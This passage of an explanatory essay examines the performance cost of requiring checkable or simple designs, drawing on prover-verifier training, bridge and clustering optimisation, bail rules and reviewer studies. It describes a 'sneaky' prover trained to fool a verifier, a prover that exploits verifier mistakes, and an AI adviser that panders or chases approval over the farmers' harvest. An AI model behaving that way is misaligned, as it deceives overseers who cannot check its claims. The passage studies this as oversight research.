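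Despite this objection, a short specification doesn't always produce a simplified valley. A guarantee that no farm will do worse than under the rota protects whatever the farmers value in their present harvests, without the board having to list it. A rule that lets the farmers on any canal suspend the schedule would allow the swaps. Parts of a specification can also be unnecessary. CompCert translates a program through several intermediate languages, but Wang and colleagues point out that the final guarantee depends on the definitions of C and assembly language, not on an exact match with the original at each intermediate step. Similarly, the board doesn't have to specify what each gate should do in June if it can state what the farms should have by autumn.

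But the members may not agree on what the farms should have by autumn. An engineer buying an amplifier rarely has this problem. For an institution, writing the specification may be most of the work, and the AI's ability to prove things about its design doesn't make that easier.

### Harm that comes after the trial

A trial can reveal some problems that the specification omits, since farmers will notice a dry field anyway. It is much less useful for detecting slow harm. Suppose Design B, used on all 400 farms, lowers the groundwater by 30 centimetres a year. Wet and dry years also raise or lower it by about a metre. After two seasons, nobody could tell whether Design B or dry weather had caused the drop.

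The board can work out how long it would have to wait. If the yearly ups and downs have a standard deviation σ and are independent of one another, the uncertainty in the trend after *n* annual readings is

σ · √(12 / (*n*(*n*² − 1))).

If σ is one metre, the board needs nine annual readings before a fall of 30 centimetres a year exceeds twice the uncertainty in the estimated trend, a common threshold for taking a trend seriously. By then the groundwater has already fallen about two and a half metres.

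Trying Design B on only 40 farms would limit the damage it can do, but the trial would be even less informative. The groundwater would fall by about 3 centimetres a year, which would take 38 readings to detect. Comparing the 40 farms with the other 360 wouldn't help, because they all draw on the same groundwater.

Voting wouldn't help either. In the sharing game, people's votes depended mostly on how much each rule had paid them relative to what they started with. After two good harvests, farmers who had gained would have good reason to keep Design B, and the harm would fall on whoever farmed the land later.

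The board could do better by measuring the cause of the harm. Meters on the wells and canals might show within one season that more water was leaving the ground than returning to it, long before any change in the water level was clear. But the board would have to install the meters before the trial, and it would only think to do so if someone had told it that the leaking canals were feeding the wells.

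## How much performance is lost, by measurement

Researchers have directly measured how much performance is lost by requiring checkable solutions to school mathematics problems, by training models with and without the requirement. Similar studies of bridges, sorting data into groups and bail decisions mostly asked for simple designs, so their figures measure the performance lost to simplicity. Those figures still matter to an evaluator who can check a design only by reading it.

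Any figure for lost performance also depends on what the design is compared with. If the AI is right about Design B, Design A yields about 11% less than B, but it might still yield far more than the valley's farmers' previous method.

### Training a model to be checkable

Kirchner and colleagues made the most direct measurement. They first trained a large language model on school mathematics problems without requiring checkable solutions, rewarding it only for the right final answer. The model became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer because it had started to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions were largely unintelligible, even when the answer was right.

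The researchers gave contractors 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. The contractors did this reliably for solutions the model had written before the training. They were slower and made more mistakes on later solutions, especially for problems the model often got wrong, where checking is most useful.

To keep the solutions checkable, Kirchner and colleagues trained the model in a game with a much smaller one, the verifier, which estimates whether a solution is correct. In the main experiments, the verifier's initial training used about a thousandth as much computing as the large model's. The large model, called the prover, is randomly assigned to be "helpful" or "sneaky" on each problem. In either role it has to write a solution that the verifier rates as likely to be correct, but the solution has to be correct if the prover is helpful and wrong if it is sneaky.

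Each round begins with a new verifier, which learns from right and wrong solutions by the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then trains against it by writing several solutions to each problem. If *V* is the verifier's score for one solution minus the average for that problem, the prover's reward is

- *V*, if *V* is positive and the solution fits the role;
- −*V*, if *V* is positive and the solution doesn't fit the role;
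- −1, if *V* is zero or negative.

A helpful prover loses a point for a correct solution that the verifier finds less convincing than the prover's other attempts. This may be one cause of the lost accuracy. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but with that reward the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool.

The sneaky prover makes it hard for the verifier to judge solutions by appearance alone. In early rounds, the sneaky prover made several obvious mistakes per solution. In later rounds, it made subtle ones, such as translating a phrase of the problem into the wrong equation, and the next verifier had to learn to detect them.

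By the end of training, contractors could judge the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the original model's, and the prover was much more accurate than the original. It was still less accurate than the model trained only for right answers. Kim and Lee put the prover's accuracy at about 60% and the other model's at about 80%. This difference, called the legibility tax, is about a quarter of the correct answers given by the model trained only for right answers.

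An evaluator would lose less than that, because a correct answer is of no use to someone who rejects it. Suppose people misjudge 30% of the solutions from the more accurate model and 15% of those from the checkable one. These rates are invented, but their ratio is close to the one OpenAI reported for more and less optimised solutions. Out of 100 solutions from each model, people would accept 56 correct ones from the more accurate model and 51 from the checkable one, along with 6 wrong ones from each. The checkable model would therefore give them 5 fewer useful answers, although it produces 20 fewer correct ones.

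The outcome also depended on how capable the verifier was. When Kirchner and colleagues used a verifier with only a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were still hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the prover was accurate, but its solutions were again hard to follow. They could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both problems. If the pattern holds, requiring designs that an evaluator with very little understanding can check may reduce performance without making the designs easier to follow.

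In another version of the experiment, the prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, whether or not its solution was correct. In early rounds it learned to exploit the verifier's mistakes, until fewer than 20% of its answers were right. After several rounds, some verifiers became too robust for this to work. An AI trained on a water board's approvals is in a similar position, except that the board has no answer key to show it what it got wrong.

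Kirchner and colleagues think their estimate of the tax may be "overly pessimistic". They could have stopped the training for correctness earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow. They also used a single set of fairly easy problems, and their contractors had less than a minute for each solution. Someone with an hour might have coped well with the long solutions.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

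Kirchner and colleagues thought the tax might also be too high because, in their game, the same text had to serve as both the model's working and its explanation. They suggested giving these two jobs to separate models.

Kim and Lee tried this on the same kind of problem. They trained a solver only to get answers right, which raised its accuracy from 9.6% to 57.0%, and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's solution for a smaller model to check. The translator also has two roles, a faithful one that must keep the solver's answer and a sneaky one that argues for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee give the sneaky translator the right answer so that it can avoid it.

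The faithful translator earns more reward for a more convincing text if the solver was right, and less if the solver was wrong. This gives it an incentive to write up wrong answers in a way that lets the checker tell they are wrong.

On 1,024 test problems, the faithful translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. It got 56.9% of the problems right, one problem fewer than the solver. A model that Kim and Lee trained with a method similar to the older game scored 22.3%.

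That last figure probably overstates how much performance the older approach loses. The older method did not let the model reason before writing its checkable solution, and Kim and Lee say this could have been another main cause of the loss. All the models were also small, with a solver of 7 billion parameters and a verifier of 1.5 billion. Kim and Lee observed that the translator's texts generally became shorter and better structured, but the study had no human participants, so it did not test whether people could judge the texts more accurately.

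School mathematics also suits this method, because every right answer has a short argument behind it, which a translator can supply even if the solver reached the answer by some strange route. Design B may have no such argument beyond its certificate. If the AI chose some feature of the schedule only because it did well in ten thousand simulated seasons, a translator can't turn that into a page of reasons that a farmer could check. It would have to cite the simulations, change the design, or make something up. Splitting the work between solver and translator therefore avoids the performance lost by making an AI think in a readable way, but an evaluator still has to turn down good designs that have no checkable case.

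### Better models and weaker readers

If there is a trade-off between checkability and accuracy, the most accurate models might write the least usable reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) looked for this pattern in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, using 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 openly available models. The problems were competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They gave a much weaker model increasingly long openings of each piece, from a few per cent up to the whole, and recorded whether it could finish the problem correctly. A model's "transfer utility" is the weaker model's average accuracy over all these lengths. For a fair comparison, they used only problems that all the large models had solved.

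The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, solved 81% of problems and came eleventh out of twelve for transfer utility. Kimi-K2-Thinking, third in accuracy at 70%, came first. Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, which is weak. The correlation between the twelve models' published overall rankings on the two measures is only about −0.17.

Their results on length are more directly relevant to the concern that checkable designs must be simple. Gemma-3-12B wrote the shortest reasoning, averaging 686 tokens (words or pieces of words), and ranked seventh. Magistral-Small wrote the second shortest and ranked last. OpenReasoning-32B averaged 5,716 tokens and ranked second. Reasoning with explicit steps helped the weaker models more, even when it contained repetition and changes of direction. Requiring checkable reasoning could therefore make it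 longer.

The comparison doesn't show how much performance any of these models would lose if its developers trained it to be easier to follow, because the models also differ in size, maker and training. The readers were small AI models, not people. Transfer utility partly predicted how well a weak model could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, but it predicted this less well for questions that depend on facts.

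### A bridge girder redrawn by hand

Bridge designs are easier to score than reasoning because engineers can calculate how much steel each one needs. The deck of a suspension bridge usually rests on a hollow steel box girder, stiffened inside by upright plates called diaphragms. Engineers have built these girders in much the same way for about 60 years. In *Closing the gap towards super-long suspension bridges using computational morphogenesis*, Baandrup, Sigmund and colleagues (2020) used a computer to redesign the inside of one from scratch.

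A program redesigned the inside of a 25-metre section of the Osman Gazi Bridge in Turkey, keeping its outer shape and road surface. It divided a model of the section and its two neighbours into 2.1 billion small blocks, then moved steel between blocks over 400 steps to make the section as stiff as possible with a fixed amount of material. The calculation took up to 85 hours on 16,000 processor cores.

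In the resulting girder, curved panels and struts replaced the usual upright diaphragms and carried the load straight to the hangers, the cables that hold the girder up. In a conventional girder, the load zigzags through the plates. The new shape was too complicated and costly to manufacture, so Baandrup and colleagues studied it, drew several simpler versions by eye, and kept the best. That version has six diaphragms in each section, where the conventional girder has five. Four of the six curve towards the hangers, and extra plates run lengthwise near the hangers.

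With the same amount of steel, the simplified girder was 12.7% stiffer than the conventional one. Baandrup and colleagues treat this as a 12.7% weight saving, since a stiffer layout needs less steel to reach the same stiffness. When they also optimised the thickness of the plates, the saving rose to 28.4%. An earlier study had optimised the plates of the conventional girder without changing its layout, and saved 13.8%. So roughly half of the gain required the new layout. A lighter girder also needs thinner cables and smaller towers, so the total saving for the bridge is about 13,000 tonnes of steel, including 8,200 from the girder.

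All these figures compare the simplified girder with the conventional one. To work out how much of the saving was lost through simplification, we would need the saving from the computer's original shape, which Baandrup and colleagues don't give. They used that shape only as a qualitative guide. Its smallest blocks were up to 17 millimetres across, while the thinnest plates in a real girder are 6 millimetres thick. To get a detailed picture at that resolution, they let steel fill 3% of the space, compared with 1.3% in the actual bridge.

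The nearest substitute is *Optimization of Truss Girders in Cable-Supported Bridges Including Stability* (2020), a study from the same university and engineering company. It reports weight savings of up to 45% for girders made of bars, and possibly 54% with further changes. If the figures were comparable, the simplified girder would weigh 30% more than one that saves 45%. But that study was conceptual and used a different method and constraints, so 30% is at best a hint of the size of the loss.

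Baandrup and colleagues simplified the shape mainly to make it buildable. They did not need to simplify it to judge it, because standard engineering software can calculate the stiffness of any shape. But they kept the new girder about as complicated as the old one partly "to convince structural engineers about feasibility". How much steel that added is also unknown.

The researchers expected readers to object that nobody needs a supercomputer to replace five straight plates with six mostly curved ones. They answer that nobody would have known to try this without seeing the computer's result. Koster and colleagues similarly found their simple rule for the shared pool by studying an AI planner. The girder is still a preliminary design. Engineers would have to check it for buckling, fatigue and vibration in the wind before building it, and a lighter girder may well vibrate more.

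### How far simple bridges fall short of the best one

*Theoretically optimal forms for very long-span bridges under gravity loading* (Fairclough, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) calculates how little material a bridge would need if its design didn't have to be simple. The program covers the space around the deck with a grid of points. From all the cables and struts that could connect two points, over 2 billion in the largest calculation, it finds the combination that carries the load with the least material. Most of the load on a very long bridge is the bridge's own weight, so each cable or strut is slightly curved and varies in thickness to avoid using more steel than it needs.

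The bridge that needs the least material is a dense fan of struts and cables that would be extremely difficult to build. Fairclough and colleagues used it to design simpler bridges, in which each tower splits into two or three pylons that spread out from the base. They also optimised the two familiar kinds of long bridge, the cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck, and the suspension bridge, in which the deck hangs from a main cable. The table shows how much more material each form needs than the theoretical best, calculated from the researchers' reported volumes.

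| Form | 1 km span | 2.5 km span | 5 km span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three split pylons | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Two split pylons | 7% | 9% | 12% |
| Cable-stayed | 21% | 26% | 38% |
| Suspension | 40% | 50% | 73% |

A simple form derived from the best one loses little performance. At a span of 5 kilometres, it loses about the same percentage as a program loses in running speed with the verified compiler CompCert. Keeping to a familiar form loses several times as much, and the loss grows with the span. The longest suspension bridges of recent decades are also much shallower than the optimised one in the table. The main cable of Japan's Akashi Kaikyo Bridge dips by about a ninth of the span. A suspension bridge with those proportions and a 5-kilometre span would need about 11 times as much material as the best form of the same height.

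For an evaluator, these are two different policies. A water board that asked for the best schedule that could be found, then had it simplified until the board could follow it, might lose a few per cent in performance. It might lose far more if it accepted only schedules like its existing ones, particularly if the valley's problem had grown beyond what those schedules could handle. The bridge figures can't be used to estimate a water board's loss under either policy, but they show that the two losses can differ greatly in the same problem.

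Fairclough and colleagues considered only gravity, not wind or other moving loads, and their simplified bridges would still be hard to build. If the steel can bear only a ninth as much stress when squeezed as when pulled, a suspension bridge needs 36% more material than the best form, instead of 73%.

### The price of explainability

Computer scientists have proved limits on how much worse a clustering can be when it must take a readable form. Clustering means sorting items into groups of similar ones. Suppose the water board wants a small number *k* of standard watering schedules instead of one for every farm. It describes each farm by several measurements, such as soil depth, slope and salt content, on comparable scales. It then looks for *k* groups, each with a typical farm at its centre, and gives the whole group the schedule that suits the centre. A farm's misfit is its distance from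 that centre, which is the sum of the differences in all the measurements. The best grouping has the smallest total misfit. This problem is called *k*-medians, and a version called *k*-means adds up squared distances instead.

In the best grouping, each farm belongs to the group whose centre is nearest, which depends on all the farm's measurements at once. *Near-optimal Algorithms for Explainable k-Medians and k-Means* (2021) points out that people find it hard to tell which group an item is in, let alone interpret the whole grouping. *Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* (2020) proposed instead defining the groups by a tree of yes-or-no questions, each about a single measurement, such as "Is the soil deeper than 60 centimetres?" A tree with *k* groups needs *k* − 1 questions. A farmer can follow the answers down the tree to see why the farm got its schedule.

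The price of explainability is the total misfit under the tree divided by the total misfit under the best unrestricted grouping. Laber and Murtinho (2021), in *On the price of explainability for some clustering problems*, describe it as the loss that is unavoidable if the groups have to be explainable. For *k*-medians, Gupta, Pittu and colleagues (2023), in *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, proved that it is never more than

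1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(*k* − 1)).

The bound is 2 for two groups, 3.8 for ten and 6.2 for a hundred. It can't be improved much, because there are data on which every tree has a price of nearly the natural logarithm of *k* when *k* is large.

The sum can be derived by following one farm through the simple tree-building method that Gupta and colleagues analysed. The method picks a measurement and a threshold at random, keeps the resulting question if it separates centres that are still together, and repeats until every centre is alone. Suppose a farm is at distance 1 from its own centre and at a much larger distance *D* from each of the others, and differs from each centre in a different measurement. While *j* of the other centres are still on the farm's side of the tree, the thresholds that would cut it off from its own centre cover a length of 1, and those that would harmlessly remove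 one of the others cover a length of *jD*. So the chance that the next question cuts the farm off from its own centre is 1/(1 + *jD*), or roughly 1/(*jD*).

A farm that loses its own centre ends up with one at distance *D*, so this stage adds about *D* × 1/(*jD*) = 1/*j* to the farm's expected misfit. Summing the stages from *j* = *k* − 1 down to *j* = 1 and adding the original distance of 1 gives the formula above.

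The loss grows with the number of groups because more groups need more questions, and any question might put the farm on the wrong side. It grows slowly because, while many other centres are still present, a random question is much more likely to remove one of them than to misplace the farm. For *k*-means the loss can be far greater, because squaring the distances greatly increases the penalty for a farm in the wrong group. Gupta and colleagues report that in the worst cases this loss grows at least in proportion to the number of groups.

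These multiples apply to the misfit, not the harvest. If misfit under the best ten groups reduces the valley's harvest by 1%, and the loss is proportional to misfit, the best tree would reduce the harvest by at most 3.8%. The bounds also describe the worst possible data. A valley where deep soil, gentle slopes and low salt mostly occur together might lose almost nothing.

*Explainable k-Means and k-Medians Clustering* describes two kinds of tree that these bounds do not cover. The first kind uses too few measurements. Some data need a number of measurements proportional to *k* before any tree can do reasonably well. On such data, a board that wanted twenty groups but asked only about acreage and soil depth would have no limit on its loss. The second kind comes from a standard method for building decision trees, which can produce arbitrarily bad groups even when a good tree exists. A board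 that rejects a poor design because it was required to be readable may therefore be overlooking a better readable design that the method failed to find.

The loss also depends on what counts as explainable. *SpEx* (2025) reports that researchers who allowed a richer kind of tree could reproduce any *k*-means grouping exactly, though the trees were arguably harder to understand. Limiting each question in the tree to a single measurement is convenient for proving theorems, but a water board could choose something in between, such as a few questions that each combine two measurements.

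### A points system for bail

Before a trial, a judge has to decide whether to release the defendant or hold him in jail. *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) describes a method, called select-regress-and-round, for writing points systems for such decisions. Jung and colleagues published a later version of the study in 2020 as *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*. An analyst selects a few relevant facts, uses regression, a standard statistical technique, to estimate how much weight each should have, and rounds the weights to small whole numbers. For example, weights of 0.93, 1.88 and −0.47 could be scaled up and rounded to 2, 4 and −1. A judge could then add up the points mentally.

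On bail decisions, these rules did better than human judges and as well as a sophisticated statistical model. On 22 other datasets from different fields, they rivalled regression models that used far more of the available information. The loss from simplicity was therefore close to zero. This fits Rudin's argument about noisy outcomes, since nobody can predict very accurately who will turn up in court.

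The points system's advantage over judges may be less impressive than it sounds. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites Dhami and Ayton's finding that a simple decision tree using a few facts could accurately model bail decisions in the United Kingdom. If American judges decide in a similar way, the points system replaced one simple rule with a better one. The comparison also involves some guesswork, because court records can't show what jailed defendants would have done if released.

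The comparison with the statistical model also can't measure what is lost by leaving out unrecorded facts, because both the points system and the model used only recorded ones. For example, a judge may know that the defendant's sister has promised to drive him to court, but neither the points system nor the model can take that into account. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* argues that judges should decide more individually when highly relevant information, including morally relevant information, isn't readily available for training an algorithm. Scott would probably make the same argument about farmers.

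A bail rule is more like an institution than a bridge is, because it governs how a public body treats people. But it covers only one decision, which courts make many thousands of times and whose result they can record within months. Someone designing a bail system would also have to decide who hears appeals, how long a hearing lasts and what happens to people who can't pay.

### Comparing the losses

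These results can't be averaged, because 20 points of accuracy, 6% more steel and a multiple of misfit have no common unit. They do suggest that the timing of the requirement affects how much performance is lost. Kim and Lee searched freely and simplified afterwards, as did Fairclough and colleagues, and both teams lost little. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded checkability while the model was learning to solve the problems, and lost much more. Only Kim and Lee compared both orders on the same task, and the difference they found has a second possible cause, described above. The points system for bail was also an exception to this pattern, since it was simple from the start and lost almost nothing.

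Of the cases in the table, the shared-pool game of Koster and colleagues most resembles an institution in one important respect, because people could change their behaviour in response to the rule.

| Case | What it lost | Compared with | Resemblance to designing an institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, one model (Kirchner and colleagues) | About 20 points of accuracy | A model trained only for right answers | Slight: each problem has one known answer |
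| School mathematics, solver and translator (Kim and Lee) | 0.1 points of accuracy | The solver alone | Slight, for the same reason |
| Simplified girder (Baandrup and colleagues) | Unknown; it saved 28.4% against the conventional girder | No figure exists for the unsimplified shape | Slight: software can calculate stiffness |
| Split-pylon bridges, 5 km span (Fairclough and colleagues) | 6 to 12% more material | The theoretical best under gravity | Slight: one load and one measure of cost |
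| Explainable groups, *k*-medians (Gupta and colleagues) | At worst, 3.8 times the misfit for ten groups | The best unrestricted grouping | Some: institutions often sort people or places into classes |
| Bail points system (*Simple rules for complex decisions*) | Almost nothing | A complex model using recorded facts | Fair: a real public decision, but only one |
| Shared-pool game (Koster and colleagues) | A little surplus, or none | An AI planner that is hard to explain | Fair: people respond to the rule, but only four of them |

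## Whether human evaluators reject good but unfamiliar designs

Evaluators may reject an AI's design even if it is excellent. Critics who draw on Scott expect this mostly with unfamiliar designs, and they expect an AI trained on approval to stop proposing them. Most of the evidence on such rejections comes from science, where reviewers, like a water board considering a plan, judge research proposals from a description before anyone has tried them.

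### Why an adviser would hold back the better design

*Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser who knows how good each project is and a decision-maker who doesn't. Both gain the full value of whichever project the decision-maker adopts, so they agree on which is better. But she can also keep things as they are, which is worth something to her and nothing to the adviser. He therefore wants her to choose the better project, but would rather she adopt the worse one than neither.

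In the example, Project One is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7, Project Two is equally likely to be worth 4 or 6, and keeping things as they are is worth 5.2. An honest adviser recommends Project One when it is worth 7, and the decision-maker accepts. When Project One is worth 1, he recommends Project Two, which is worth 5 on average. That is less than 5.2, so she always refuses it, even when it is worth 6.

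The adviser can do better by being less honest. When the projects are worth 1 and 4, he recommends Project One, the worse one, a third of the time. When he recommends Project Two, it is therefore worth 6 three times out of five and 5.2 on average, so the decision-maker no longer has a reason to always refuse it. In equilibrium, where neither of them can gain by changing strategy alone, she accepts it a quarter of the time. At that rate, he gains as much on average from recommending a Project Two worth 4 as from recommending a Project One worth 1, which she always accepts. Her average result is 5.75, compared with 6 if she had let him choose.

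Che and colleagues call this pandering. In their example, the adviser panders towards Project One, even though its average value is 4 and Project Two's is 5. Project One can be the better project only if it is worth 7, so a recommendation for it is more persuasive. The model therefore doesn't imply that advisers favour familiar options, and an AI that pandered in this way could even favour a long shot.

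An adviser favours familiar designs if the decision-maker expects less of unfamiliar ones. Suppose the water board's AI can offer one familiar design and one unfamiliar one. The values of both kinds follow an exponential distribution, one of the cases Che and colleagues discuss, in which small values are common and very large ones are rare. Familiar designs are worth 6 on average, unfamiliar ones are worth 3, and the valley's present arrangement is worth 5.5. The unfamiliar design is better a third of the time. If the AI always recommended the better design, the familiar designs it recommended would be worth 8 on average and the unfamiliar ones 5. The board would refuse all the unfamiliar ones, because their average is below the 5.5 it already has.

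Now suppose the board accepts every familiar design the AI recommends and a share *q* of the unfamiliar ones. The AI gains from recommending the unfamiliar design only if *q* times its value is greater than the value of the familiar one. The unfamiliar designs that pass this test are worth, on average,

3 + 6/(2 + *q*),

which equals 5.5 when *q* is 0.4. So the AI recommends an unfamiliar design only if it is more than 2.5 times as good as the familiar one, which happens a sixth of the time. The board accepts 40% of those recommendations. It therefore adopts the unfamiliar design in one case out of 15, although that design is the better one in five cases out of 15.

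The board in this example is right that unfamiliar designs are usually worse, and the AI's goal is for the board to get the better design. The loss arises because the board can't check what the AI tells it, not because anyone is prejudiced against new ideas. Che and colleagues note that their problem would become trivial if the decision-maker could observe the value of a recommended project. In this model, a reliable check remedies pandering, and the critics' worry applies to evaluators who can rely only on their expectations about each kind of design.

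The decision-maker could also let the adviser choose. Che and colleagues find that whenever the adviser panders, this is better for her than taking his advice. In the valley, it would raise the board's average result from 6.75 to 7. But it works only because the adviser and decision-maker agree on which project is better, and an AI with its own aim might disagree. An AI trained only to win approval would ignore the harvest and recommend whichever kind of design the board accepts more often, however good the other was.

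### How reviewers score novel proposals

In the model, the board is right to expect little of unfamiliar designs. Real reviewers may expect too little. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied this by running part of a grant competition at an American medical school. The school had received 150 proposals for research on endocrine disease. Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned 15 of them to each of 142 researchers at the school, who scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was scoring it.

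Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of life science papers. A librarian gave each proposal standard subject keywords, about 12 on average, which make 66 pairs. The researchers adjusted the evaluators' scores for subject, the author's publication record and features such as length. A straight line fitted to the adjusted scores fell by 2.67 points from the least novel proposal to the most novel, slightly more than the standard deviation of all scores. Most of this fall came from the most novel fifth of proposals. At low levels of novelty, scores rose as novelty increased.

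These low scores may or may not have been mistakes. Boudreau and colleagues assigned reviewers at random, but they couldn't randomize how novel the proposals were, and nobody observed how good the proposals were. They think reviewers misjudge ideas that don't fit what the reviewers already know, but they can't rule out that very novel proposals turn out worse on average. If reviewers do misjudge such ideas, averaging more reviewers' scores wouldn't help, because all the reviewers would make the same kind of error.

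Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers did not give novel projects more widely spread scores than ordinary ones. If novel projects produce both more failures and more great successes, as one might expect, reviewers who recognised this should have spread their scores more widely. Boudreau and colleagues ask whether reviewers can perceive the chance of a great success at all. This matters for an evaluator who can try several designs and keep the best, because one great success could make up for many failures.

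The random assignment gives firmer evidence about expertise. Reviewers whose research was closest to a proposal scored it about a point lower than those whose research was furthest away, probably because they noticed more faults. So evaluators who know less about a subject may be more lenient, rejecting fewer good designs but also accepting more bad ones. All the reviewers were accomplished medical researchers, though, and the farmers on a water board might behave differently.

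Scientists also seem to prefer AI-written ideas that resemble their own. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had AI models propose hypotheses about the questions in recent papers, and 6,749 scientists who had written those papers rated the hypotheses. The scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled the ones in their papers. How likely they thought a hypothesis was to be true affected their willingness more than twice as much as how novel they found it. Their preference for similar hypotheses may be reasonable, because many of them had presumably found support for their own hypothesis and therefore had evidence for similar ones. The study collected only ratings, so it can't show whether the scientists passed over better ideas.

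Social scientists, whose subject is closest to the design of institutions, tolerated risky ideas more than life scientists did. They also rated the AI's ideas as less novel, less feasible and less likely to be true than scientists in any other field did.

### Proposals that looked better than they were

To find out whether reviewers are right about a proposal, someone has to carry it out. In an earlier study, experts scored research ideas about language models and rated those from an AI system using Claude 3.5 Sonnet higher than those from human experts. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one of these ideas, within their preferred topics. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their idea and wrote a short paper about the results. A new group of 58 reviewers scored this work without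 knowing whether the idea came from a person or an AI. The table gives the average scores out of 10 before and after the ideas were carried out.

| Measure | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | AI's ideas, before | AI's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

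Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The AI's ideas also ended with lower scores, but that final difference could be due to chance because there were only 19 expert ideas and 24 AI ideas.

The reviewers judged the AI's ideas more novel and liked them more, but the ideas then disappointed. This is the opposite of the error the critics predict. An evaluator who relied on the first scores would have adopted designs that looked better than they were, which a rule about checking is supposed to prevent.

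Si and colleagues found that reviewers of the original proposals had often assumed the method would work. Reviewers of the finished papers could see whether it had, and they also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements. Another cause was that some of the AI's proposals had impressed reviewers with ambitious studies involving human participants. The researchers replaced these with cheaper automatic tests in six cases, but leaving out those six ideas didn't change the conclusion.

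*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) argues that evaluators can also mistake the fluency of AI-written ideas for quality, and suggests having a model rewrite all submissions in one style before anyone scores them. It also cites research finding that evaluators who assess feasibility before novelty select more innovative ideas on average, while those who assess novelty first select a more varied set.

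In most cases, the scores before the work only weakly predicted the scores after it, which suggests that reviewers were both approving bad proposals and rejecting good ones. As an extreme case, suppose 20 of 100 proposals are good and the scores are unrelated to quality. An evaluator who approves the 50 highest-scoring proposals will, on average, approve 40 bad ones and reject 10 good ones. These rejections would be harmful, but they would be random, so they wouldn't favour tidy or familiar designs.

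All the ideas in the study were new ways of prompting language models, which someone can test within three months. Newer AI models may also propose ideas that do better when tested. But any evaluator who judges designs only by their descriptions has to guess how well they will work, as the first reviewers did.

### Whether evaluators can learn

An evaluator who rejects good designs because they are unfamiliar might stop doing so after studying some. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions. The grandmasters learned from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

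AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that were stronger along the line of play AlphaZero chose than along lines it rated worse. They kept a pattern only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples of it and if it matched AlphaZero's games better than it matched human games. They treated the remaining patterns, fewer than 2% of the candidates, as new chess ideas that people might be able to learn.

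In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it further, provoking a pawn move that weakened the defences of Black's king, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, which by the usual count exchanges 9 points for 6. This worked because of the pawn move, without which White would have been losing.

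Each grandmaster first looked for the best move in a set of positions. They then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, with no explanation in words, and tried new positions that used the same ideas. The table shows how often they found AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
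| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, they improved from 25% to 47%. They did better on eight of the 13 ideas, the same on three and worse on two.

Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept because they tested only four grandmasters. No comparison group studied other positions, so the grandmasters may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues had also discarded every idea that the weaker program couldn't learn, so the study doesn't show how much of what AlphaZero knows a person could learn.

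The grandmasters also had good reason to trust AlphaZero as a teacher, because it plays better than they do and anyone can confirm this from game results. A water board that learned from examples chosen by an AI with an aim of its own might learn to accept bad designs.

If evaluators do learn, false rejection is partly temporary. But an AI trained on their approval may learn from the early rejections before the evaluators improve. In the earlier hypothetical example, evaluators approved 60% of plain plans and 20% of equally good intricate ones, and three rounds of retraining turned an even mix of proposals into one that was 96% plain. If the evaluators instead learn quickly, approving 20% of intricate plans in the first round, 40% in the second and 60% from then on, the share of plain plans still rises to 75% and then to 82%.

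It then stays at 82%, because equal approval rates don't change the AI's mix of plans. The evaluators no longer reject good intricate plans unfairly, but the AI now proposes far fewer of them. To restore the original mix, the developers would have to ask for more intricate plans or return to an earlier version of the AI.

### Judging AI-made plans and policies

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), four human reviewers scored 32 one-page research proposals without knowing who had written them. Each of the eight projects had one proposal by a person and three by AI models. The human reviewers rated the AI proposals about as highly as the human ones, but AI reviewers scored the AI proposals about a point higher than the human ones. Replacing human evaluators with AI systems could therefore introduce a new bias towards a recognisable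 AI style. Because the reviewers judged only proposals, their scores don't show which would have worked best.

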